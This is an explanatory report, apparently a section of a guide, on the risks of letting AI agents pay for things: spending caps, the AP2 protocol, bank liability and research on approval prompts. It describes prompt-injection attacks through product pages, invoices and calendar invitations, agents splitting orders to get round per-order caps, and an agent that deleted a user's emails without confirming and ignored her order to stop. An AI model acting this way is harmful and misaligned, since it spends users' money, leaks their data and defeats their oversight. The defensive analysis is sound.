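The losses in this table are the most an agent could spend, before any refund or legal protection.

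| Method | Largest possible loss | What the agent learns | What the merchant learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored card number | The card's remaining credit, or the balance of a debit account plus any overdraft | A number that works at almost any shop | The same number, which it may keep |
| Logged-in shop account | Whatever the shop will sell to the saved cards | Past orders and addresses | Little beyond an ordinary order |
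| Virtual card with a cap | The cap, once for every period in which it resets | A number that works until the cap or expiry date | A number of limited use to a thief |
| Payment token restricted by merchant, amount and time | The set amount, at one shop, before the deadline | Usually no card number | The order and the delivery address |
| Purchase the user completes | Nothing, unless the user pays | The basket | The same as from any customer |

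A stored card is the most exposed payment method because its number works almost everywhere. Hiding the number from the model, as Muse does with passwords, doesn't reduce what the agent can spend. A debit card is riskier than a credit card because the money leaves the user's account at once, and the user may be short of money for rent while the bank investigates the charge.

An agent can charge a credit card with only its number, so someone who wants help with shopping has no reason to connect the card's online account. Sataua quotes Bagheri's warning that an agent with access to a credit card can immediately read all its past transactions. That is true if the user connects the account.

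Giving an agent access to a logged-in shop account confines its purchases to that shop. This is a weak limit if the shop sells nearly everything, and many large shops sell gift cards, which a thief can resell. The order history can also reveal as much about the user as a calendar.

A virtual card is an extra card number that the user can cap, freeze or delete without replacing the real card. Users need to check whether the cap resets, because a $200 monthly cap allows $2,400 of spending in a year. The card may also work at any shop unless the user locks it to one.

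A payment token replaces a card number and works only under conditions set when it is issued. A token limited to $130 at one grocer until 8 p.m. can't be used at any other shop, even if an attacker copies it. But the token doesn't control which items the agent buys, so a hijacked agent could still spend the $130 on the wrong things.

The agent can fill the basket and send the user a link to complete the purchase. This takes the user a minute or two and prevents purchases they never saw, though they may still approve a poor one.

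Giving an agent the login to a bank account would be riskier than anything in the table, and large US banks now refuse to allow it. According to Albu (2026), in *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts*, Citi doesn't let outside agents log in or make transactions, although customers can give some data-sharing services read-only access. Bank of America wants a human to approve money leaving an account, and is keeping its restrictions until it works out who is liable for payments an agent authorises.

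The banks also have a commercial reason to keep agents out. Albu cites an estimate that JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that earn no interest, and that paying 3% on them would cost the three banks $47 billion a year. An agent that moved idle cash to an account that pays interest would help its user at the bank's expense. The banks' safety argument may still be right, but they would have a motive to make it even if it were wrong.

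### A weekly grocery order

Suppose a user normally spends $120 a week on groceries and lets an agent place the order under four rules. No order may exceed $150, the weekly total may not exceed $200, the agent may use only two named grocers, and it may not start subscriptions. The agent then goes wrong and spends as much as it can, and the user notices ten days later when reading the card statement.

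| Spending limits in force | Worst loss in ten days |
|---|---|
| $150 per order only, with an order every hour | $36,000, or the card's limit if lower |
| $150 per order and $200 per calendar week | $600 |
| $150 per order and $200 in any seven days | $400 |

A calendar-week cap allows $600 because ten days can touch three calendar weeks. The agent could spend $200 late on Sunday, $200 during the following week and $200 on the Monday after that. If the cap covers any seven consecutive days, the agent can spend $200 on the first day and $200 a week later. For a cap of this kind, the worst loss is

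*W × (⌊T ÷ 7⌋ + 1)*,

where *W* is the weekly cap, *T* is the number of days before the user notices, and the half-brackets mean rounding down. A user who looks only after 30 days could lose $1,000. One who gets a phone alert for every charge and reacts the same day could lose $200. Halving the cap would also cut the ten-day loss to $200, but it would block the usual $120 order.

An agent can easily get around a per-order cap by splitting a purchase. With only this cap, if the user asks for $420 of party food, the bank refuses a single order but accepts three orders of $140. Even an agent that hasn't been hijacked might do this, because the large order failed and smaller ones let it finish the errand. With the weekly cap also in place, the bank refuses the second order because it would bring the total to $280. The per-order cap is still useful against a single large mistake, such as ordering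 40 chickens instead of four.

The weekly total also has to be counted in one place. An agent with two virtual cards, each capped at $200, can spend $400. If the agent's own software keeps the count, two orders sent at the same moment might both pass before it records either. The card issuer is better placed to keep the count because every charge has to go through the issuer.

The merchant list stops the agent from paying an unknown website, but it does less to control what the agent buys from the grocers on the list. A bank usually sees the shop and the total but not the items, so it can't tell $150 of gift cards from $150 of vegetables. Only the grocer, or a payment system that checks the basket, could enforce a ban on gift cards.

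Subscriptions need their own rule because they can stay under every spending cap. A grocer might offer a free month of delivery membership and then charge $12.99 a month. The free signup and each later charge fall well below the limits, but the 11 charges in the first year total about $143. A token that allows only one charge would block the later payments, but the user might still owe them until someone cancels the membership.

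Limits can also be too tight. Grocers weigh meat and replace items that are out of stock, so the final price may differ from the basket's. A token for exactly $118.40 could fail if a chicken weighs slightly more than expected. An allowance of 10% or 15% would avoid most of these failures and reduce protection only slightly.

### How a signed purchase instruction works

A spending cap limits the amount but doesn't record what the user wanted. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) records this in "mandates", digitally signed statements of what an agent may buy and how much it may pay. The signature lets anyone check which key signed a mandate and whether anyone has altered it since. PayPal, which promotes the protocol to developers, argues that without a common standard it would be unclear whether the merchant, the card issuer or the card network is accountable for an agent's purchase.

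When the user is present, a $118 grocery order works roughly as follows under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*:

1. The agent chooses the groceries and asks the grocer for a checkout.
2. The grocer signs the checkout, which fixes the items and prices. It can't later pretend that it offered something else.
3. The agent prepares two mandates. The *Checkout Mandate* covers what the user is buying and goes to the grocer. The *Payment Mandate* covers the payment and goes to the bank or wallet that supplies the card. Both contain a hash of the grocer's checkout, a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed an item.
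4. A "trusted surface", such as a confirmation screen, shows the user the details and asks for approval. AP2 doesn't allow a language model to run this screen, so the agent can't reword what the user sees.
5. The user's approval produces the signatures on both mandates.
6. The bank or wallet checks the Payment Mandate and issues a payment token.
7. The grocer checks that the Checkout Mandate matches the basket it signed, and its payment company checks that the token belongs to this checkout.
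8. The grocer and the payment company return signed receipts, which can serve as evidence in a dispute.

The signature in step 5 can come from the user's own credential or from a key held by the company that provides the agent. The company's key gives the bank weaker evidence of the user's approval, because a company the bank trusts is vouching for that approval, whereas only the user could sign with their own credential.

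Version 0.2, released in April 2026, also lets the agent buy while the user is away. The user signs "open" mandates beforehand, which set limits such as "groceries from these two shops, up to $150". These mandates include the agent's public key, so another program can't use them. The agent later signs "closed" mandates for the actual basket, and the grocer and the bank compare the closed mandates with the user's limits.

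The bank can therefore verify that the signatures are genuine and that the payment is within the user's payment limits and belongs to one particular checkout. It doesn't normally see the shopping list, because that is in the mandate the grocer receives. These checks partly solve a problem raised at a banking conference in November, which is that a bank may see what an agent spent without seeing what the shopper authorised (PYMNTS, *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions*, 2026).

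AP2 also limits splitting by barring the agent from presenting an open mandate again unless the previous attempt failed. But this rule relies on the agent to comply, and AP2 treats the agent as a potential attacker, so the companies that check mandates also have to record which ones an agent has already used. If a user allows repeat purchases, these companies must keep a running total too.

### What a valid signature fails to show

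Suppose hidden text on a product page tricks the agent into adding three $40 bottles of olive oil to a family's grocery order. The grocer signs the basket, the agent signs the mandates, and the total is $149. Every check passes because the user signed a $150 spending limit that didn't restrict how much could go to oil. The limit can also be wrong. If the user says "about $50" but the agent writes $150, a user who approves the limit without reading it has authorized the agent to spend up to $150.

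*Whispers of Wealth* (2026), an early security test of the protocol, draws the same distinction. AP2 gives strong guarantees about what the agent carries out but doesn't constrain how it decides. In the test, which used version 0.1, malicious content changed the agent's product rankings and exposed user data even though the mandates were signed.

*Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough independent study so far. It examines version 0.2 of the protocol, lists 48 threats and rates eight of them high in at least one of five ways of deploying it. The study assumes that nobody can forge a signature, so an attacker has to target something else, such as the catalogue, the agent's tools or the messages between agents. Its demonstration attacks cover all eight high-rated threats.

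The researchers found no complete public deployment of AP2 to attack, so they built their own. Their results show that these attacks are possible, but not how often they would succeed against a bank's or retailer's finished product, which might have more checks. As of August, the case for the protocol's safety in everyday use still rested largely on its design.

Wagman (2026), in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, sums up the gap as "Authorization to spend is not authorization to judge." AP2's signatures protect the user against a grocer who raises the price afterwards or a thief who alters the order. But if the agent was misled and the basket was wrong from the start, the same records are evidence that the user authorised it, which may make things harder for the user. AP2 leaves open how banks should use these records in a dispute.

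### OpenAI's protocol and the card networks

OpenAI and Stripe published a rival to AP2, the Agentic Commerce Protocol, in September 2025. In its original design, the shop sends the agent a priced basket and the user confirms it in ChatGPT. A payment company then issues a token limited to a maximum amount, a single merchant and an expiry time, and the shop charges it through its usual system. These limits are about as tight as AP2's, but the proof that the user confirmed is weaker, because the shop and the bank mostly have to trust OpenAI on that. AP2's advantage is smaller when the agent's provider also signs the AP2 mandates.

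The card networks Visa and Mastercard announced schemes in April 2025 that replace the card number with a token tied to a particular agent, so the issuer can recognise and limit the agent's purchases. Visa later added a way for agents to identify themselves to shops by signing their web requests. This could address complaints like Amazon's that Muse didn't identify itself properly, although a shop that doesn't want agents can use the same signature to block them.

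The rules are still changing. Visa's rules of October 24, 2026 added duties for companies that run agents but no separate rules for disputes over agents' purchases, according to Chargeflow, which sells software for handling such disputes.

Independent security work seems to have concentrated on AP2. Aviv and colleagues also cite a survey that found recurring types of attack across seven agent-commerce protocols, and another study that found none fully secures both the user's authorisation and accountability for the final payment. A low limit on the token probably matters more to a user than the choice of protocol.

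### When an agent's purchase binds its user

If an agent orders the wrong kettle in the United States, the user usually still has a contract with the shop. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law from 1999 that every state except New York has adopted, allows programs to form a contract even if no human reviewed what they did. Its official comments treat the program as a tool, and the person who uses a tool is generally responsible for the results. A federal law has a similar rule, provided that the program's action is legally attributable to the person.

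PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can’t Pay for Their Mistakes* (2026) notes that existing US law gives no way to hold an agent liable, so a person or a company must bear any loss.

Under the model law, an individual who makes an error while dealing with a shop's program can sometimes cancel the purchase if the program gave no chance to correct the error. The individual must notify the shop promptly and must not have benefited from the goods. This plainly covers a shopper who types 11 instead of 1. The rule fits agents poorly because it applies to errors made by an individual, and it is unclear whether an error by the shopper's own agent counts.

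It is also unclear how far the 1999 rules apply to AI agents. The drafters had programs with fixed instructions in mind, but in their comments they anticipated software that learns and left courts free to adapt the definition. In a 2020 case about automated trading, Singapore's Court of Appeal upheld trades at about 250 times the market price. To decide whether there had been a mistake, it looked at what the programmer of the profiting party's software knew. That approach is harder to apply to a language model, whose developers can't list in advance what it will buy.

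### When a US bank has to refund the money

What the bank owes a consumer is a separate question from whether the contract with the shop is binding. US rules limit a consumer's loss from unauthorised payments, so the dispute is usually over whether the payment was authorised.

Regulation E covers debit cards and electronic transfers from bank accounts. Under the text and official interpretation in the CFPB's *§ 1005.2 Definitions*, a transfer is unauthorised if someone other than the consumer starts it without actual authority and the consumer gets no benefit from it. A transfer by someone to whom the consumer gave the card or code doesn't count as unauthorised unless the consumer has already told the bank that this person no longer has permission. If a user lends their brother a debit card for $50 of groceries and he spends $500, the user is liable for the full $500.

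If an agent is treated like a brother who was given the user's card, the user pays when it overspends. The law firm alert Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026) takes this view and considers the question of who is liable, the user or the bank, "largely settled". On this view, disconnecting the card in the agent's settings may not be enough, because the user's protection against later charges depends on notifying the bank.

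Other lawyers are less sure. Baird Holm, another US law firm, sees "a mass of unanswered questions" about purchases that exceed the user's limits. Lande (2026) warns that agents could greatly increase what banks owe under Regulation E. The wording leaves some room for argument because the exclusion applies to a "person", which the regulation defines as a human being or an organisation, and software is neither. A bank could reply that the user gave access to the AI company, which is an organisation. If the user runs the agent on their own computer, a court might treat the payment as the user's own.

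Liability is hardest to settle when an attacker hijacks the agent. A transfer counts as unauthorised if a thief obtained the card or code from the consumer by fraud. So if an attacker tricks an agent into revealing a debit card number and spends $400 with it, the bank probably has to refund most or all of the money. But if the attacker tricks the agent into paying the $400 itself, the user may not recover the money, because the bank can argue that the agent had permission to pay and merely exceeded its authority.

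Regulation Z, which covers credit cards, limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use to $50. It treats helpers much as Regulation E does, and a cardholder is generally liable when someone they allowed to use the card exceeds that permission. It also lets cardholders dispute charges for goods that the shop didn't deliver as agreed, which helps if the shop sends the wrong item but not if the agent ordered the wrong item.

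| What happened | Who probably bears the loss in the US | How settled this is |
|---|---|---|
| The agent buys a poor product within its limits | The user, apart from any right to return it | Largely settled |
| The agent exceeds its instructions with a card the user gave it | The user, until they notify the bank | Settled for human helpers, and probably the same for agents |
| A thief steals the card number from the agent and uses it | Mostly the bank, if the user reports it in time | Largely settled, though some banks' terms suggest otherwise |
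| A hijacked agent pays the thief | Unclear | Open |
| The AI company's fault causes the wrong purchase | Unclear between the user and the company | Open |

A user's liability for unauthorized transfers depends on how soon they report the problem. For a lost or stolen debit card, they owe at most $50 if they report the loss within two business days of learning of it, and at most $500 after that. Liability becomes unlimited for further transfers that occur more than 60 days after the bank sent the first statement showing the problem, if earlier notice would have prevented them. Benton (2025) sets out these tiers for the Federal Reserve in *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act*. If the user hasn't lost a card or code, they owe nothing for transfers within the 60 days. Someone who leaves an agent running and never reads a statement could therefore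 lose this protection.

### Banks' new terms

In November 2026, several large banks changed their terms to make customers bear losses caused by AI agents. The Korean news report *씨티은행, AI 에이전트가 해킹당해도 고객 책임…JP모건·PNC 이어 약관 고쳤다* (송, 2026) states that Citi now treats everything an outside agent does with a customer's access as the customer's own act, even if the agent is hacked. PNC and Citizens made similar changes, and Wells Fargo's took effect on November 24. Hindustan Times' *JPMorgan, Citi, Bank of America warn customers they could be liable* (2026) reports that JPMorgan and Bank of America have also warned customers about liability.

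These terms may be weaker than they look. Under Regulation E, as Benton explains, a bank can't use a contract to make a consumer pay more for an unauthorised transfer than the rule allows, and it can't increase the amount because the consumer was careless. If a thief steals a login from an agent and empties the account, the bank can't make the transfer authorised by saying so in its terms. The terms have more force where the law is unclear, such as when a hijacked agent sends the money. California is now examining whether banks are unfairly shifting these losses onto customers, according to PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026).

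The Consumer Bankers Association, a trade group for banks, says in a white paper that existing consumer rules have "an uncertain application to agentic payments", and that clear limits on liability gave people the confidence to adopt electronic payments after 1978. The new terms are hard to reconcile with that history, because they would leave customers who try agents with less protection. But a bank could fairly object to refunding mistakes made by software that it didn't choose and can't inspect.

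The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2025) wants the act behind Regulation E changed to close gaps in protection for people tricked into paying fraudsters. Its proposals predate Muse and Dots and concern payment fraud in general, but someone whose hijacked agent pays a thief is in a similar position.

Goodwin sees the main legal risk in disputes between users and the platforms that start payments for them, where the law is much less developed. The AI company behind such a platform chose the model, designed the permission screen and can fix a fault for every user, so there is a good case for making it pay when a defect causes the loss. Deciding what counts as a defect will be harder, because a model that buys the wrong kettle once in 200 orders may be as reliable as anyone knows how to make it.

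### The position in Britain and the EU

Under Britain's Payment Services Regulations 2017, too, a payment is authorised only if the payer agreed to it, and the payer can agree in advance. Banks must promptly refund unauthorised payments. A separate scheme, which began in October 2024, reimburses people whom a fraudster tricks into sending a bank transfer.

An agent's payment to a fraudster may not be covered by either scheme. *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, from the British think tank RUSI, gives the example of a small business whose agent may pay routine invoices below £1,000. A fraudster sends an invoice with hidden text that gives new bank details, and the agent pays. The bank can argue that the first scheme doesn't apply because the owner authorised the agent to pay invoices. The second scheme covers fraud that manipulates, deceives or persuades "a consumer",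 but here the fraudster deceived software.

The owner could reply that permission to pay known suppliers never included paying a stranger. RUSI points out that the rules don't settle whether a customer setting up an agent consents to the broader or the narrower permission. Users can improve their position by giving the narrower one in writing, for example by allowing payments only to saved payees at verified account details. This would also block the attack, as long as the agent can't edit the list of payees.

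The UK competition regulator has said that consumer law applies to personal agents. This is relevant to what an AI company owes its user, but it doesn't determine whether a bank has to refund a payment.

EU payment law has the same basic test of consent. The payer normally bears at most €50 of an unauthorised payment, but can lose the whole amount through gross negligence. US banks, by contrast, can't use a customer's carelessness to increase the customer's share of the loss. Giving an agent a banking password might count as gross negligence, though probably not if the user connected the agent through a method the bank supports. EU and UK banks must ask for a second proof of identity for many online payments, with exceptions such as small amounts and trusted payees, so an agent with only a stored card number will often have to stop and wait for its user.

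The European Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act on November 11, 2026. According to Chargeflow, Article 26, which covers contracts that AI agents conclude for consumers, would require disclosure of conflicts of interest and settings that let the consumer control the agent, with fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) notes that the Parliament and the member states' governments have yet to take positions on the proposal. Control settings might prevent some wrong purchases, but they wouldn't by themselves determine who pays for the rest.

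### Agents that work for the buyer

Spending limits do not remove conflicts of interest, because an agent can stay within them and still favour a shop that pays its maker. PYMNTS's *Banks Say Consumers Unsure AI Agents Are on Their Side* (2026) reports that a group of global banks has warned about safety in agent commerce. Banks compete with AI companies for customers' trust, but consumer groups have raised the same concern.

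Consumer Reports, the US product-testing organisation, is working with Stanford's Digital Economy Lab on agents that are "loyal by design", meaning they put the user's interests first. Consumer Reports' *What Happens When an AI Agent Works for You?* illustrates the plan with the example of replacing a broken dishwasher. The agent prepares a shortlist from the organisation's test results, the user picks a model, and the agent orders it. When the new dishwasher leaves a musty smell, the agent writes to the manufacturer, checks the return policy and eventually arranges a refund.

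The project ranks these tasks by how hard they are to build. Research is the easiest because the agent only reads. Checking an account is of medium difficulty, and buying is medium to high because it puts money at risk and needs "robust confirmation". Returning the dishwasher is the hardest because the agent must check whether the user is still eligible, coordinate the retailer with the delivery company, and make sure the refund arrives.

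The plan deals with errands that go as intended before those that don't, and it leaves out haggling and negotiations between agents. Its ranking is still useful to anyone choosing an agent today, because a product that can buy things may not yet be able to return them. Users should find out who will handle a return before letting the agent pay.

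## How well approval prompts and permission rules work

Many of the limits described so far, such as filters, spending caps and checking systems, can stop an unusual action and ask the user whether to allow it. This helps only if the user refuses the bad requests. Several of the earlier cost estimates relied on a guess that users would catch half of an agent's errors in an approval prompt. Experiments from 2026 give a better idea of the real share.

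### Asking, reviewing and setting rules

In the simplest design, the agent asks the user to approve every action. To reduce the number of prompts, a second AI model can review each proposed action, let ordinary ones through and send only the doubtful ones to the user. The user can instead write permission rules in advance, such as "never delete anything".

In August 2026, Yan compared these designs in a study of 113 people in the United States who did not work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant through one day of 18 actions, which included sorting an inbox, arranging an airport trip and sending messages. The day's stated goals required 11 of these, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach, in which the assistant proposed to phone the airport, add $12 travel insurance, buy a $25 lounge pass, permanently delete an old work timesheet, announce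 the trip publicly, read the user's bank transactions and read the user's private messages.

One group approved or refused each of the 18 actions. For another group, Claude Sonnet 5 had reviewed the actions beforehand, letting eight run and sending the other ten to the user, including all seven overreach actions. The remaining participants first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. Five routine actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

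| | Approve every action | Review by a model | Rules written by the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreach blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Overreach prompts that users approved | 40% | 46% | 67% |
| Total time spent, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

People who wrote their own rules blocked the least overreach. After statistical adjustment, their blocking rate was 20.1 percentage points lower than that of people who approved every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1) and 14.5 points lower than that of people with the automatic reviewer (3.2 to 25.8). Only the first difference remained reliable after Yan corrected for the number of comparisons. All three groups allowed most of the required actions.

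The rules achieved little because most of them postponed the decision until a prompt appeared. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. This group faced 245 overreach actions, 199 of which produced a prompt. Of the 148 overreach actions that went through, participants had approved 133 at a prompt, and the other 15 ran under "allow" rules.

Private information is the clearest example. None of the required actions involved it, so a "never" rule would not have blocked any of them. Participants couldn't know this in advance, and 23 of the 35 chose "ask". When the assistant then asked to read their private messages, 17 of the 23 said yes.

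It isn't clear why people approved more after writing rules. Those who chose "never" received no prompts for that category, so the people who did get prompts may already have been more lenient. This can't be the whole explanation, because 60% of all overreach actions in the rule-writing group went through, with or without a prompt, compared with 40% in the group asked to approve every action. Perhaps writing a rule made people feel they had already dealt with the risk. Participants in all three groups reported a strong sense of control.

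The automatic reviewer did better than its group's result suggests. It flagged all the overreach actions, but people then approved 46% of them. Refusing all ten doubtful actions outright would have prevented any overreach, but the user would also have lost the airport ride and two harmless clean-up jobs.

### What one simulated day leaves out

The assistant's actions in Yan's study were simulated. Approving the lounge pass cost participants nothing, and each received $10 for about 11 minutes of work whatever they clicked. People may be stricter with their own money and messages. More than a third of the assistant's actions were overreach, which is presumably a far higher share than in a working product.

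Overreach also isn't always harmful. Even in the strictest group, 88% approved the call to the airport, and many travellers would be glad of it. It is odd to count a travel insurance purchase as a failure of protection if the user knowingly agreed to it. However, Yan had asked participants beforehand what an assistant should be allowed to do. In the group that wrote rules, participants received a total of 56 prompts for overreaching actions that they themselves had earlier said the assistant should never take, and they approved 24. They may have reconsidered after seeing the details, or they may have clicked without thinking.

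A single day can't show how well rules work over months. Writing the rules took about 31 of the 129 seconds, and people need to do it only once. If later days looked the same, the rules would save about 45 seconds a day compared with approving everything. Users might also improve their rules with experience. Yan's four categories were too broad for a rule such as "message Jane freely, but ask before writing to anyone new", which may be why so many people chose "ask".

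Yan also added people to the rule-writing group after the first round of recruitment. Among the 94 first-round participants, the gap between the rule writers and the group that approved everything was similar, at 25 points, but only 16 of the 94 had written rules.

### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue is the tendency to stop reading prompts after approving many of them. Each harmless prompt slightly strengthens this habit. Suppose a user gets 11 prompts a day and one in 500 is for a harmful action. A harmful prompt then appears about every six weeks, and a user who approves everything unread makes the right choice 99.8% of the time.

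Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, approve 93% of its permission prompts, according to a figure cited in *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026). There seems to be no comparable public figure for Muse or Dots. A high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading the prompts, because most requests may deserve approval. The important figure is how often people approve requests they should refuse.

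The researchers' own survey of 107 software practitioners is more direct evidence of fatigue. About 48% said they read permission requests carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, and the true share is probably higher, since people may not notice or admit it. One programmer complained of having to click something "every 10 seconds", which defeated the purpose of using an agent.

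Fatigue affects some prompts less than others. In the same survey, 77% said they checked more carefully when a request was to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 64% did so when a request was unexpected. The respondents were programmers describing their own habits, though. Someone who uses an agent for errands probably sees fewer prompts, but may find it harder to tell which ones are unusual.

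When every action needed their approval, Yan's participants spent about eight seconds on each prompt and still approved 40% of the actions they hadn't requested. They hardly had time to get tired, so fatigue can't be the only reason people approve such actions.

### When to ask during a long errand

An agent that asks for approval less often has to choose when to ask. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2026; first released in October 2025) treats this as a scheduling problem. An early mistake can spoil every later step if the user checks only at the end, but a user who checks every step might as well do the errand themselves.

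The researchers watched eight people supervise agents on tasks such as planning a trip. People usually confirmed whether the result looked right, searched the history for the first mistake, told the agent how to correct it, and waited while the agent redid the rest. The model adds up the time that all this takes. If the user has verified everything up to step *i*, and the next check comes after step *j*, the expected time to finish is

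*T(i, j) = c + P × R(j) + Σ P(m) × [d + f + r + R(m − 1)]*, summed over the steps *m* = *i* + 1 to *j*.

Here *c* is the time the user takes to confirm, and *P* is the chance that every step since the last check is correct. *P(m)* is the chance that the first mistake is in step *m*. If there is a mistake, the user spends time *d* finding it and *f* explaining the correction, and the agent spends *r* redoing steps *m* to *j*. *R* is the shortest expected time still needed from a given step. A program starts at the last step, where the user always checks, and works backwards to find the best place for each earlier check.

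The model makes four assumptions:

- A result is clearly either right or wrong.
- The user doesn't know the task well, and so searches for a mistake from the last check onwards.
- A mistake carries over into later steps.
- Once the user has verified a step, everything before it is correct.

In a test with 48 people, the researchers simulated agents that filled a shopping cart, edited images and played a cooking game. Each participant tried both the model's schedule of checks and a single check at the end. The schedule cut the average time by 13.54%, from 265 to 229 seconds, and 39 participants (81%) preferred it.

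The time saved depended on where the agent made the mistake. In the shopping task, each of the eight steps took the agent 20 seconds. If it makes a mistake in step 2 and the user checks only at the end, it has to redo seven steps, which takes 140 seconds. With a check after step 4, it has to redo only three steps, which takes 60 seconds. If the mistake is in step 8, the earlier check saves nothing. Across all the tasks, the schedule cut the time by about 29% when the mistake came early and by 2% when it came in the middle, but increased it by 4.5% when it came late.

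Six of each participant's seven trials contained a mistake, so the average saving would be smaller with a more reliable agent. The researchers assumed that the shopping agent got each step right 87.5% of the time, so it would complete all eight steps without a mistake 34% of the time. At 99% per step, it would do so 92% of the time, and the model would generally schedule fewer checks. The test also didn't compare the schedule with asking the user at every step.

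The model's assumptions don't fit some errands well. In two of the early hotel bookings, the agent chose a slightly more expensive hotel with better transport links, and participants couldn't say whether that was a mistake. The model also counts only time and assumes that the agent can redo any step, but it can't take back an email sent to the wrong person. Zhou and colleagues suggest compulsory checks before high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent is. For personal errands this is probably the more important rule, because a wrong payment is a bigger problem than a wrong item in an unpaid basket.

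### What a prompt should say

An approval prompt can describe the next action accurately without showing its effect. Suppose a user tells an agent to send Jane only the hours when the user is busy. Hidden text in an invitation then leads the agent to copy the whole calendar, including event titles, into a file named "availability". The agent asks the user to approve sending "availability" to Jane. The recipient and file name both look right, so the user would have no reason to refuse without knowing what the agent had copied into the file.

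In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested four prompts on requests like this and on some whose harm was visible in the action itself. They gave each prompt to 20 volunteers, who made 12 decisions each. Half of the requests broke a restriction the user had set.

| What the prompt showed | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
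|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact action, including the file and recipient | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The exact action, the user's original instruction and a log of every step | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined effect stated in one place | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

From the last version, the user would learn that the agent built the file from full calendar entries and that sending it would give Jane those entries. The user would have to judge whether this breaks the instruction.

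Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The benefit of stating the combined effect is less certain. After adjustment, the rate of harmful approvals was 7.9 percentage points lower than with the log, which contained the same facts, but the 95% interval ran from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. When the harm depended on several linked steps, volunteers approved 7 of 30 requests with each version.

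Better prompts also take longer to read. If the user's time is worth $30 an hour, replacing the short description with the longer, combined version costs about 14 cents more per prompt, and the user catches another 31% of the harmful requests. By the earlier arithmetic, the longer prompt is worthwhile when the expected loss from the action is above about 46 cents, ignoring the extra legitimate requests that people refuse. It is therefore worth using for the non-refundable hotel room in the earlier example, where the expected loss is $8, but not for the restaurant table, where it is 7 cents. Using the longer prompt for every action would also tire the user sooner.

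The agent shouldn't write the text of the approval prompt. Zhou and colleagues saw an agent's activity list record a click on July 4 when the screen showed July 9. A user who approved that description would be approving something that wasn't happening. Hossain and colleagues therefore take the details from a separate record of what the agent did, quote the user's instruction word for word, and link each claim to the step that supports it. They warn that a confident but wrong summary could mislead people more than no summary, and they haven't yet tested whether users would notice that a summary was wrong.

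A prompt should also show whether the user can undo the action. Deletion worries people partly because they may not be able to reverse it, and 69% of the practitioners surveyed by Salerno and colleagues were less likely to allow it. Salerno and colleagues conclude that permission systems should make reversibility clearer. For a dental booking, a prompt might read: "Book a check-up for Tuesday at 8:30. The clinic will get your name, phone number and insurer. You can cancel free of charge until 8:30 on Monday, and after that it costs $50." This takes a few seconds to read and includes the commitment, the information shared and the cancellation deadline.

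For actions that the user can easily undo, Yan suggests replacing the approval prompt with a short countdown during which the user can cancel. The countdown has to finish before the action leaves the agent's control. Mistral AI's *Safety and approvals* warns that its agent's stop button may not work, and that if an action has already reached an outside system, users should "consider it as done".

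### What Muse and Dots let users set

Muse asks the user to approve each purchase separately, even if they have connected the shop and saved a card, according to GeekRadar's *Meta launches Muse in the UK* (2026). Its rules for messages can be looser, as the "Allow Always" setting in the keyboard sale showed, although a message is often harder to undo than a purchase.

*OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (Steele, 2026) reports that an agent's owner approves each purchase with a check such as Face ID or a fingerprint, and that OpenAI expects users to delegate more over time. A fingerprint is good evidence that the right person approved the purchase, but it doesn't show whether they checked what was in the basket.

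OpenAI lets users choose a default permission for connected apps before they connect any account. In shared workspaces, administrators can set a different rule for each app, and the "Always ask" option covers reading information as well as acting on it.

Auto-review, OpenAI's separate check on a dot's actions, resembles the reviewer in Yan's study. In the ChatGPT desktop app, it is one of three modes, alongside "ask for approval" and full access. OpenAI's *权限*, a help page on permissions, recommends starting with "ask for approval" for most tasks. The other two appear in the menu only after the user enables them in the settings.

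Yan's results suggest that a reviewing model can be good at spotting actions outside the request, though the test used only seven scripted examples. Yan also cites a stress test with deliberately ambiguous instructions, in which automated permission systems missed some actions that went too far. Everyday requests are often vague, so users can help the reviewing model by saying what they don't want as well as what they do.

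Other companies offer standing permissions that are narrower than "always". Anthropic says that even when a user lets Claude for Chrome act freely on a website, it still asks before downloading a file, entering potentially sensitive information or granting an authorisation. With a similar exception, Muse might have asked before giving out the seller's address. Mistral AI lets users set rules for individual functions of a connected service, so an agent could search a mailbox freely but ask before sending anything.

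An agent could also suggest narrower rules. Yan proposes that after a user approves several messages to the same person, the agent might offer to stop asking about that recipient. Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, since the approvals may only reflect fatigue. Yan would require the user to confirm the new rule, but someone who has approved the last ten prompts without reading them may well approve that one too. It would be safer to offer such rules only for actions the user can undo.

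### Instructions and enforced limits

In early 2026, an AI safety director at Meta told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting" and gave it access to her real inbox. The agent began deleting her messages anyway and, as Yan recounts, didn't stop when she told it to.

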